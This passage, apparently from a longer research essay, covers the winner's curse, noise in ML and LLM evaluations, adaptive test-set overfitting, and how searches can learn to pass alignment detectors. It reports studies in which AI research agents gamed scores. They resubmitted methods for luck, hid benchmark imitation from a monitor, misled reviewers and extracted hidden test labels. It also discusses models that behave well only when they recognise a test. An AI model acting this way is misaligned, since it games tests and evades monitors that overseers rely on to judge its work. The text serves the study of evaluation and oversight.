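The candidate with the highest true value among the 150 averages 2.65, so the search's pick also falls short of it by an average of 0.78. Overstating the winner's value and picking the wrong winner are separate problems, and one can be large while the other is small. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and a noise standard deviation of 1.

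| Gap between neighbouring true values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the winner | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Chance of picking the best alternative | 33% | 73% | 92% | 98% |

When the three candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one wins, but the winning score overstates the winner's value the most. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. Because of a simulation error, the first version of the paper reported an overstatement of only 0.22 at a gap of 1, so the overstatement shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than that version suggested.

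### Repeats against breadth

With $k$ tests per candidate, the noise variance falls to $s^2/k$, but the budget covers fewer candidates. The table applies the formulas to a budget of 150 tests, with $t = 1$.

| Tests per candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 150 | 75 | 50 | 37 | 18 |
| Winning score, $s=1$ | 3.75 | 2.94 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 1.93 |
| Winner's true value, $s=1$ | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.72 |
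| Winner's true value, $s=0.5$ | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| Winner's true value, $s=2$ | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.49 |

With $s = 1$, the search that tests every candidate once produces the highest winning score, but it finds a slightly worse candidate than the search that tests half as many candidates twice each. Comparing the two searches by their winning scores would therefore favor the worse search.

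Testing fewer candidates more than once is better than testing more candidates once when the noise is large compared with the differences between candidates. With 150 tests, testing 75 candidates twice is better if $s$ exceeds about $0.74\,t$. With 10,000 tests, the break-even point falls to about $0.46\,t$, because $m$ grows more slowly in a large pool. Doubling the number of candidates from 5,000 to 10,000 raises $m$ by only 5%, compared with 10% for doubling it from 75 to 150.

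The spread $t$ also changes during a search. A random sample of configurations includes some terrible ones, and a single test is enough to reject those. Once the search has narrowed to good configurations, their true values lie close together while the noise may be as large as before. Repeating tests then helps much more than it did at the start.

### Repeats in an architecture search

Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, measured this trade-off with real training runs. They searched for networks that outline organs in medical scans and scored each one from 0 to 1 by how well its outline overlapped with an expert's. One version of the search trained each network once and scored it on a fixed set of scans. A second version trained each network five times, holding out a different fifth of the scans each time.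 A third did this for three different divisions of the scans, for 15 trainings per network. All three versions had the same total number of trainings. At the end, they retrained the best networks with new random seeds and new divisions of the scans.

The table shows the results for 30 prostate scans and a budget of 3,000 trainings. The search method, SAGOMEA, is an evolutionary algorithm with a surrogate model. Each figure is an average over the five best networks from each of five searches.

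| Trainings per network | 1 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks the budget allows | 3,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Score during the search | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.713 |
| Score after retraining | 0.719 | 0.722 | 0.717 |

The search with single trainings reported by far the best score, but almost all of its advantage disappeared on retraining. Some of the 0.058 gap may exist because the fixed set of scans was easy to outline. But an easy set would raise all scores by a similar amount, so it can't explain why the gap grew. When the budget rose from 375 trainings to 3,000, the search score rose by 0.014 and the retrained score by 0.007. With TPE, the density-based method, doubling the budget from 1,500 to 3,000 raised the search score from 0.767 to 0.770, while the retrained score fell from 0.718 to 0.716.

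There is stronger evidence against trusting the search score than for training each candidate five times during the search. Of the four search methods, only SAGOMEA found networks that were significantly better after retraining when it used five trainings instead of one. This happened at the largest budget on the prostate scans and at three of four budgets on a set of heart scans, and the differences were 0.003 or less. Fifteen trainings were never significantly better than one, and at the smallest budget, which covered only 25 networks, they did much worse (0.689 against 0.712).

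Dushatskiy and colleagues also compared two good networks whose true scores differed by about 0.01. When they trained each network once, they picked the better one in 17 of 30 trials, barely more than the 15 expected by chance. They picked it in 21 trials with five trainings of each network and in 29 with fifteen. Among the top fifth of networks in one search, the rank correlation between scores from two random seeds was below 0.1, so a single training of each ranked them almost at random.

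### How large the noise is

Planning a search requires an estimate of $s$, and there is a good one for image classifiers. In *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) built a surrogate benchmark for DARTS, a space of more than $10^{18}$ network designs. They trained 500 designs with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of a design's accuracy across seeds averaged 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points.

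This much noise matters because good designs differ by little more. If one design is better than another by 0.1 points, a single run of each picks the right one about two times in three. If all 500 designs were equally good, the best single run would still score about half a point above the average. Zela and colleagues found that the noise tends to be smaller for the best designs but is still too large for one run to rank them correctly.

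In language models, the noise depends heavily on the stage of training and on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a model with 3 billion parameters trained with three seeds, which changed both the initial parameters and the order of the data. The gain from adding a preliminary stage of training on artificial data was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gain varied less than the scores because each comparison used the same seed with and without the extra stage, which cancelled out part of the noise. A search can do the same by giving all its candidates the same few seeds, although three seeds are too few to show how much this helps in general.

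Fine-tuning on small datasets is much noisier. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on older tests of language understanding. On COPA, where the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event, the variance across seeds was 12.8, so the standard deviation was about 3.6 points. The best of five seeds would therefore score about four points above the average. The paper found no seed that did consistently better across tasks, although some practitioners believe that seed 42 does.

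The error bars usually reported with benchmark scores reflect the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that scores varied between runs by roughly twice the usual error bar. The researchers had previously compared training recipes assuming that repeating a recipe would give the same score.

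**Estimating noise from one run.** Training a large model several times to measure $s$ is usually too expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of one billion parameters, changing the initial parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. When these models' scores varied a lot on a benchmark, a single model's score also varied a lot between its last checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training. The variation between a run's last checkpoints can therefore indicate its seed noise without more training runs.

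On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of a one-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. A developer who kept the best checkpoint would report a score nearly a point too high. Averaging the scores of the last checkpoints reduces this noise, and Heineman and colleagues found that it also improved predictions of how larger models would do.

They then compared benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the range of scores across models trained on different data and the noise is the variation between final checkpoints. This is close to the ratio $t/s$ in the formulas above. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as large ones. Signal alone and noise alone were both poor predictors. For example, a benchmark with little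 noise still can't separate candidates that all score the same.

**Noise in the evaluation.** Randomness in a model's answers also affects its test scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper end looks too high, because independent random answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Some of these figures may be the distance between the lowest and highest score. The paper also makes the more modest claim that chance easily changes one or two answers, each worth about three points.

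*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two parts of this uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Another equally good set of questions might favour a different model, and asking the same questions again won't reveal this.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the data noise, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. The table shows how far apart two typical models' scores must be for the difference to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when one model solves about half the problems.

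| | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing total scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Comparing problem by problem | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise in such paired comparisons, so averaging answers can help a search a lot. Averaging leaves the data noise, which matters most for the winner. A candidate that won because the questions happened to suit it will win again on the same questions, so a confirmation test needs new questions as well as new seeds.

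### Retests, races and shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to retest the finalists and ignore the scores used to select them. The noise in the new test did not affect the selection, so a single finalist's new score is right on average.

Retesting only the top candidates also makes better use of a budget than testing every candidate equally often, because it avoids repeating tests on candidates that are almost certainly poor. Suppose a team with a budget of 150 tests tests 100 candidates once each, then tests the top ten five more times each. With $t = s = 1$, the candidate with the best average over its six tests has a true value of about 2.25, compared with 1.96 for the best equal division of the same budget.

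The winner's average over the six tests would still be too high, at about 2.6, because the team used the same tests to choose it from the ten finalists. This is a smaller version of the curse. To get an unbiased estimate, the team needs to run one more round of tests on the winner alone.

A racing method spreads the retesting over many rounds. It tests every candidate a few times, drops those that are clearly behind the leader, and keeps testing the rest. Successive halving is similar, but it gives the survivors longer training runs instead of more tests. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two candidates' averages after three tests each has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82. If three candidates have averages of 2.4, 1.9 and 0.3, the last is 2.6 standard errors behind the leader, so a race with a cut-off of two standard errors drops it and keeps the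 other two.

If the remaining two candidates really differ by 0.5, each needs about 32 tests before that gap equals two standard errors. A race between near-equals can therefore use up the budget on a choice that hardly matters, so a sensible rule also stops when the remaining differences are too small to matter. The cut-off for dropping candidates should also be lenient, because every round gives a good candidate another chance to fall behind through bad luck, and a dropped candidate cannot recover.

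### Correcting the score without a retest

When no budget remains for more tests, a calculation can correct the winning score. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that combines each score with what was known about the candidates beforehand. In the normal model, this adjustment, called shrinkage, multiplies a score's distance from the pool's average by $t^2/(t^2+s^2/k)$, where $k$ is the number of tests behind the score. With $t = s = 1$ and one test each, it reduces the winning score from 3.75 to 1.87. If the assumed distributions are correct, the corrected score is right on average for every candidate, including the one the search selects.

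The calculation needs values for $t$ and $s$. Repeating a few tests gives an estimate of the noise variance, and subtracting that from the variance of all single scores gives an estimate of $t^2$.

If all candidates have had the same number of tests, shrinkage changes the reported values but not the ranking. If the number of tests differs, shrinkage can also change which candidate ranks first. Suppose candidate A scores 3.0 on its only test, and candidate B averages 2.2 over four tests. With $t = s = 1$, A's score shrinks by half to 1.5 and B's shrinks by a fifth to 1.76, so B is the better choice.

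Shrinkage can also go wrong when most of a pool consists of small changes to an old method and one candidate is a new method. Pulling the new method's score towards the pool's average assumes that it probably performs about as well as the others. That may be false, and only more tests can show whether it is.

A surrogate model also shrinks scores, but towards those of similar candidates, so its prediction can be more accurate than the score from a single training run. Zela and colleagues tested this by fitting surrogates to one run per network design and using them to predict the average accuracy over four other runs. A graph neural network had an average error of 0.113 percentage points, compared with 0.138 for the single run's accuracy. A surrogate based on XGBoost did worse than the single run, with an average error of 0.151.

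Yan, White and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves*, report a larger benefit. Their surrogate for the DARTS space ranked designs better than averages over four real runs did, but it was fitted to more than 60,000 trained networks. On two other spaces, where they had far fewer trained networks, their surrogates were only about as good as one run. Pooling information across candidates can replace repeated runs in a large search, but a search with 150 tests has much less information to pool.

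### When harder selection stops helping

With normal noise, a larger search always finds a better candidate on average, because $m$ keeps growing with the number of candidates. This isn't true for every kind of error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out conditions under which selection fails completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Their main subject is the training of language models against a reward model, a program that scores answers the way people would, but one part of the work covers plain selection by score. Write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and accept only candidates whose score reaches a threshold $c$. As $c$ rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of the whole pool,

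$$\lim_{c\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge c] = E[V],$$

under these conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is extremely large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. Formally, $P(X_1+X_2>x)/P(X>x)$ tends to 2 as $x$ grows.
- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors, so that $x^p\,P(V>x)/P(X>x)$ tends to 0 for some $p > 1$.

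An extremely high score must come from either an exceptionally good candidate or a very large error in the score. Under these conditions, the error is so much more likely that the score is almost no evidence of the candidate's quality.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average true value of the accepted candidates can grow without limit as the threshold rises. This happens if true values have no upper limit and the error $X$ is independent of them, with a tail so thin that $P(X>x+1)/P(X>x)$ tends to 0. Normal noise meets the tail condition.

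The difference shows up at thresholds that real searches use. In the table, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error has the same standard deviation in every row, and only the shape of its distribution changes. Each figure is the average true value of the candidates that pass the threshold.

| Share of candidates that pass | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
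|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 1.24 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 2.80 |
| Laplace error | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Student's $t$ error, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.28 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so the probability of a large error falls by a constant factor with each equal increase in its size. Neither of the two results covers this case, in which stricter selection stops improving the candidates but doesn't make them worse. Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has tails heavy enough to meet the conditions for failure. With errors from this distribution, selection works best when about 3% of candidates pass, and keeping only the 0.01% with the highest scores yields candidates barely better than average.

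The three kinds of error are almost impossible to tell apart when the test is lenient. So a developer who finds that a screen works well on a few dozen candidates has learned little about how it will behave when a search picks the best of 10,000.

It is not yet known whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, and a program that searched for strings with extreme scores found none that were very high. This suggests thin tails, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that affects one text in a million. The proofs of both results also require independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be violated in practice.

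Many scores have an upper limit, such as 100% on a benchmark, so their errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but a fault in the test can have the same effect as heavy tails. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 triggers a bug that marks every answer correct, regardless of the model's quality. A search of 100 configurations probably won't include one that triggers the bug, but a search of 10,000 will include about ten. Those ten will have perfect scores, yet on average they will be no better than the rest of the pool.

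The size of the winning score can reveal such an error. With 150 candidates and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.41, the best score should be near 3.75, and the chance that any score exceeds 8 is about one in a million. A score of 8 is therefore far more likely to come from a fault than from a very good candidate. If the error occurred in only one run, a retest will reveal it, and using the median of several tests prevents one extreme score from determining the result. If the candidate itself triggers the fault, the error is a mismatch, and only a different test can detect it.

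## When the search learns to pass the test

In the calculations above, a test's errors did not depend on how the search worked. But a search that uses test results to choose or change what it tries next can learn to produce candidates that pass the test without having the property that matters.

### Redrawing against training on a detector

Suppose a developer wants an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intend. The developer has a long list of training ideas, of which 10% give an aligned model, and a misalignment detector, a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. One strategy is to train a model on a random idea, discard it if it fails, and draw again until a model passes. The odds that the passing model is aligned are

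$$\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1,$$

which is a 50% chance. About 18% of all models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average.

The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the detector to the training loss. If every misaligned model that fails the detector is close to another misaligned model that passes, the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to move to that neighbour. In the worst case, every model then passes but still only 10% are aligned. This outcome is only plausible, because nobody can say in advance which way the penalty will push training. The 50% figure for redrawing does follow from the assumptions, because the detector doesn't affect how any model is trained.

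The advantage of redrawing depends heavily on what share of ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

It also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. A reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, titled *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, calls this assumption very unrealistic, because the ideas come from one community and many differ only in a few settings. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, with 20% of the ideas working, or so hard that none work. The average is still 10%, but redrawing until a model passes now gives an aligned one only 35% of the time, because in the hard case every model that passes is misaligned. The chance that a passing model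 is aligned also falls with the number of earlier failures, from 50% if it passes on the first draw to 21% if it passes after nine failures.

Training on the detector can also be a better strategy than redrawing. As with the judges described earlier, passing the test multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. The reply points out that training on the test changes both this ratio and the odds before the test. In the example, redrawing multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by a ratio of 9. If training lowers the ratio to 3, it still does better than redrawing as long as it raises the share of aligned models before the test above 25%. If training makes the detector useless, that share has to exceed 50%. The reply suggests that the share could rise enough if training uses the test early, while the model is still too weak to fool it, and the values the model learns then persist. No measurement of either factor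 supports this yet. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can produce good behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that working against a detector is more useful when the detector is more robust.

One way to test these claims is to train a model against one of several detectors, then measure how often it still misbehaves and how often the other detectors catch it. If the misbehaviour continues and the other detectors also miss it, training has taught the model to evade detection in general.

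According to the reply, a developer who can do many runs should identify and drop bad ideas rather than draw blindly. If each idea produces either only aligned models or only misaligned ones, the developer could train three models on the same idea. If all three pass and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that the idea works is about 99%. But if one misaligned model passes, others trained on the same idea probably will too, so the true chance would be lower.

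### How much a search learns from the test

Most searches fall somewhere between redrawing at random and training on the test.

| Method | What the test results determine |
|---|---|
| Random redraws | When to stop |
| Surrogate search | Which candidate to try next, within a space someone has defined |
| Hill-climbing by an agent | How to change the best candidate so far, including in ways nobody listed in advance |
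| Gradient training | A change to every trained parameter at every step |

If a developer draws 150 candidates at random and keeps one that passes, the test could have selected only one of those 150. A search that can change course after each of 150 pass-or-fail results has up to $2^{150}$ possible paths, or about $10^{45}$, and some may lead to candidates that pass for the wrong reason. Each step of gradient training provides far more information than a pass or a fail, because it includes a direction for improving the test result.

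In the detector example, suppose the search manages to turn some share of failing models into passing ones without changing whether they are aligned.

| Share of failing models turned into passing ones | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing models that are aligned | 50% | 35% | 16% | 10% |

The test loses much of its value if the search becomes even modestly good at finding models that pass without being aligned. This risk depends on what the search can change as well as how much feedback it gets. An agent that writes its own training data has many more ways to make a model look aligned than a surrogate that adjusts only the learning rate.

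### Claude agents that search for training methods

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study of agents hill-climbing on safety tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. The trained models were small, with two to seven billion parameters.

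Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other research agents then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. An agent described each method in a short paper before seeing any results for it. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a larger model. Each approved program then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model.

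The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that improve every benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% and the geometric mean is 40%. If any benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

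The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report.

| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
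| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the truth) | 26% |

For most failures, the score is the highest of roughly 150, and picking the highest tends to inflate it (the winner's curse), as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This is one reason to rely more on tests that the agents did not optimise for.

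### What the capability check let through

A model can look safer because training has damaged it. To check for such damage, the evaluator gave every trained model 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tasks that require following precise instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval on the same test.

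With so few questions, the check rejected a method only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10.0 points for the reward hacking method and 5.0 for the social bias method. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. The loss is probably real, although that figure is rough because some of the methods used the same untrained model.

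Several of the falls in capability were just small enough to pass. A search tends to produce this result when raising safety scores lowers capability, because the methods that score highest on safety are those that lose nearly as much capability as the test allows.

The same thing happened in two larger experiments, in which twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B and another twelve trained Qwen2.5-72B. The agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour without making the model refuse more harmless requests. On GLM-4-32B, 69 of the 73 rejected models had become more likely to refuse. The highest-scoring rejected model had a safety score of 48.0. The best accepted model scored 21.6, and its refusal rating was right at the limit. Without the refusal check, the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer because it was less helpful.

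### Held-out tests and larger models

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents never learned about. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks closely resembled the ones the agents had worked on. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used different games from the same collection, so success there is weaker evidence than success on prompt injection, where the held-out benchmark switched to an agent that uses tools.

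For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score. They tested it with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, whose auditor invented new scenarios for the same kind of failure. The search had not used Petri, so these audits were a fresh test. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. A language model judged the audits, a limitation they shared with the benchmarks.

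Chen and colleagues also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, with up to 14 billion parameters. The improvements on the held-out benchmarks and in the audits remained. This is encouraging, but even these larger models are small compared with commercial ones.

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The table shows Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

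| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | A tenth of the way up | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, with almost none between the middle and the top. The top methods may have scored higher through luck, or by fitting the benchmarks more closely without making the model safer. Safety may also keep improving, but too slowly for the audits to detect. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

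A method near the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a small positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive than it was before training. A small benchmark gain is therefore poor evidence that a model has become safer.

### What happens with a single benchmark

Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on only one prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

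A repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team working on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But on tests each team had not seen, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results resemble training on the detector in the opening example. The agents received only scores, not the questions, but still found ways to raise one score without improving the behaviour it was meant to measure. Adding benchmarks, like adding a second judge, helps only if their weaknesses differ, and they may all share a flaw such as rewarding refusals.

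### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to write a training method for one of seven failures, and the team then carried it out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't correct them. That is a large disadvantage when failing to improve on one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

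The agents also had many more attempts. Six people proposed ideas for deception, while the agents tried more than 150. Even if all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 ideas would beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. In Anthropic's comparison, the best agent methods from several searches closed an average of 85% of the deception gap, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the best agent method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

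The agents reached similar scores in the 30 searches that began with a human idea and the 30 that did not. This suggests that the agents' advantage came mainly from trying methods and seeing the results, which the human participants could not do.

### Training a successor

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. It tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

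The search tried to improve the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as a fresh test. The 65% is the best score the search found, and such scores usually fall on a retest. It also covers only the ten failures in the audit. Another audit, with scenarios and a judge that the search had not used, would better measure how close the two models are.

### Cheating by the agents

After each search, another monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%.

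In 26 of the attempts, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fall into more than one group. Only one attempt reached the top three of a leaderboard, through a lucky repeat, and none became a method that the study reported.

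The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the agents still tend to write down their intentions, but warns that future models may not do so. The agents were also under little pressure to avoid detection. An agent trained to value its score more highly might hide its intentions better.

### The April 2026 study

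An earlier study gave agents more freedom to exploit the test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap recovered between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

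Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions to the evaluator as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues say this turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.

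Other agents extracted hidden answers from the score. The task had only two possible labels, so an agent could change a single prediction and see whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On a test with 1,000 questions, 1,001 submissions would be enough to learn every answer this way. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

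Agents also found shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues had prepared separate, harder test questions to catch methods that worked only on familiar data, but methods based on such shortcuts did well on those too. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated in these ways.

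The method that won on chat scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method Wen and colleagues tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but the method may also have depended on features of the small models and their data.

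The August study closed some of these loopholes. Its agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't change answers one at a time. They also had several benchmarks to improve, and a monitor checked their code before each run. The study's more reassuring results therefore come from better safeguards as well as a newer model, and they don't show that agents have stopped looking for shortcuts.

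### How fast a reused test set wears out

Even without cheating, every score that guides a search reveals something about the test questions. *Adaptive overfitting* means using what earlier scores revealed to choose later candidates that suit those particular questions.

Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and a program submits 150 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 59% by luck. The program can do better by flipping every answer in the sets that scored below half, then taking a majority vote of all 150 sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 75% on this test but only 50% on new questions.

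The theory of test sets also separates candidates chosen in advance from candidates chosen in response to earlier scores. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of questions needed for $T$ models chosen in advance as

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ is the chance that any of the scores exceeds it. For 150 models, an error of 5 points and a 5% risk, this is about 1,740 questions. If each model depends on earlier scores and gets its own new test set, the total rises to about 260,000.

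The benchmarks in the August study had about 200 questions each. At that size, the formula allows an error of 15 points for 150 models, even if each model was chosen without using earlier scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that when the choice of models does depend on earlier scores, the usual guarantee no longer gives a useful limit on the error once there are as many models as questions.

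Common statistical precautions do not solve the problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst uses held-out data to select variables, then measures the finished classifier's accuracy on the same data. The measured accuracy is too high, and cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into training and test parts, does not correct it. The paper proposes giving the analyst access to the held-out data only through a program that limits what each answer reveals, partly by adding noise. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), this approach allows quadratically more uses of the data than the standard method in the worst case.

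In practice, test sets have stayed useful much longer than this theory suggests. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. When one group built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a similar collection, scores generally fell, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study of classification contests on the website Kaggle that found no significant adaptive overfitting.

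One explanation is that different models make similar mistakes, so choosing between them reveals less about the test set than the theory allows for. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines another explanation, that a test is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers.

This evidence is less reassuring for safety searches. A test with 200 questions has about 16 times as much sampling noise as one with 50,000, and many safety tests have only two outcomes, safe or unsafe. The April agents also submitted answers in order to extract labels, which the people who tested models on ImageNet were not doing. Direct evidence on automated tuning is scarce. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) says that tuning training settings on the test set is common practice and that no earlier study had isolated its effect on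 a widely used benchmark.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after a round of use. The August study similarly used some benchmarks for the search, another to choose a finalist, and Petri for the final test. Every round uses up a test, so a laboratory that runs many such searches needs a steady supply of new ones.

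### Models that recognise tests

New questions do not help if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, because it will still pass every test it recognises. A search can favour such models even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 models. Of these, 100 are safe and pass each test 90% of the time. Another 20 are unsafe but recognise every test and always pass. The remaining 880 are unsafe and pass each test 10% of the time, independently.

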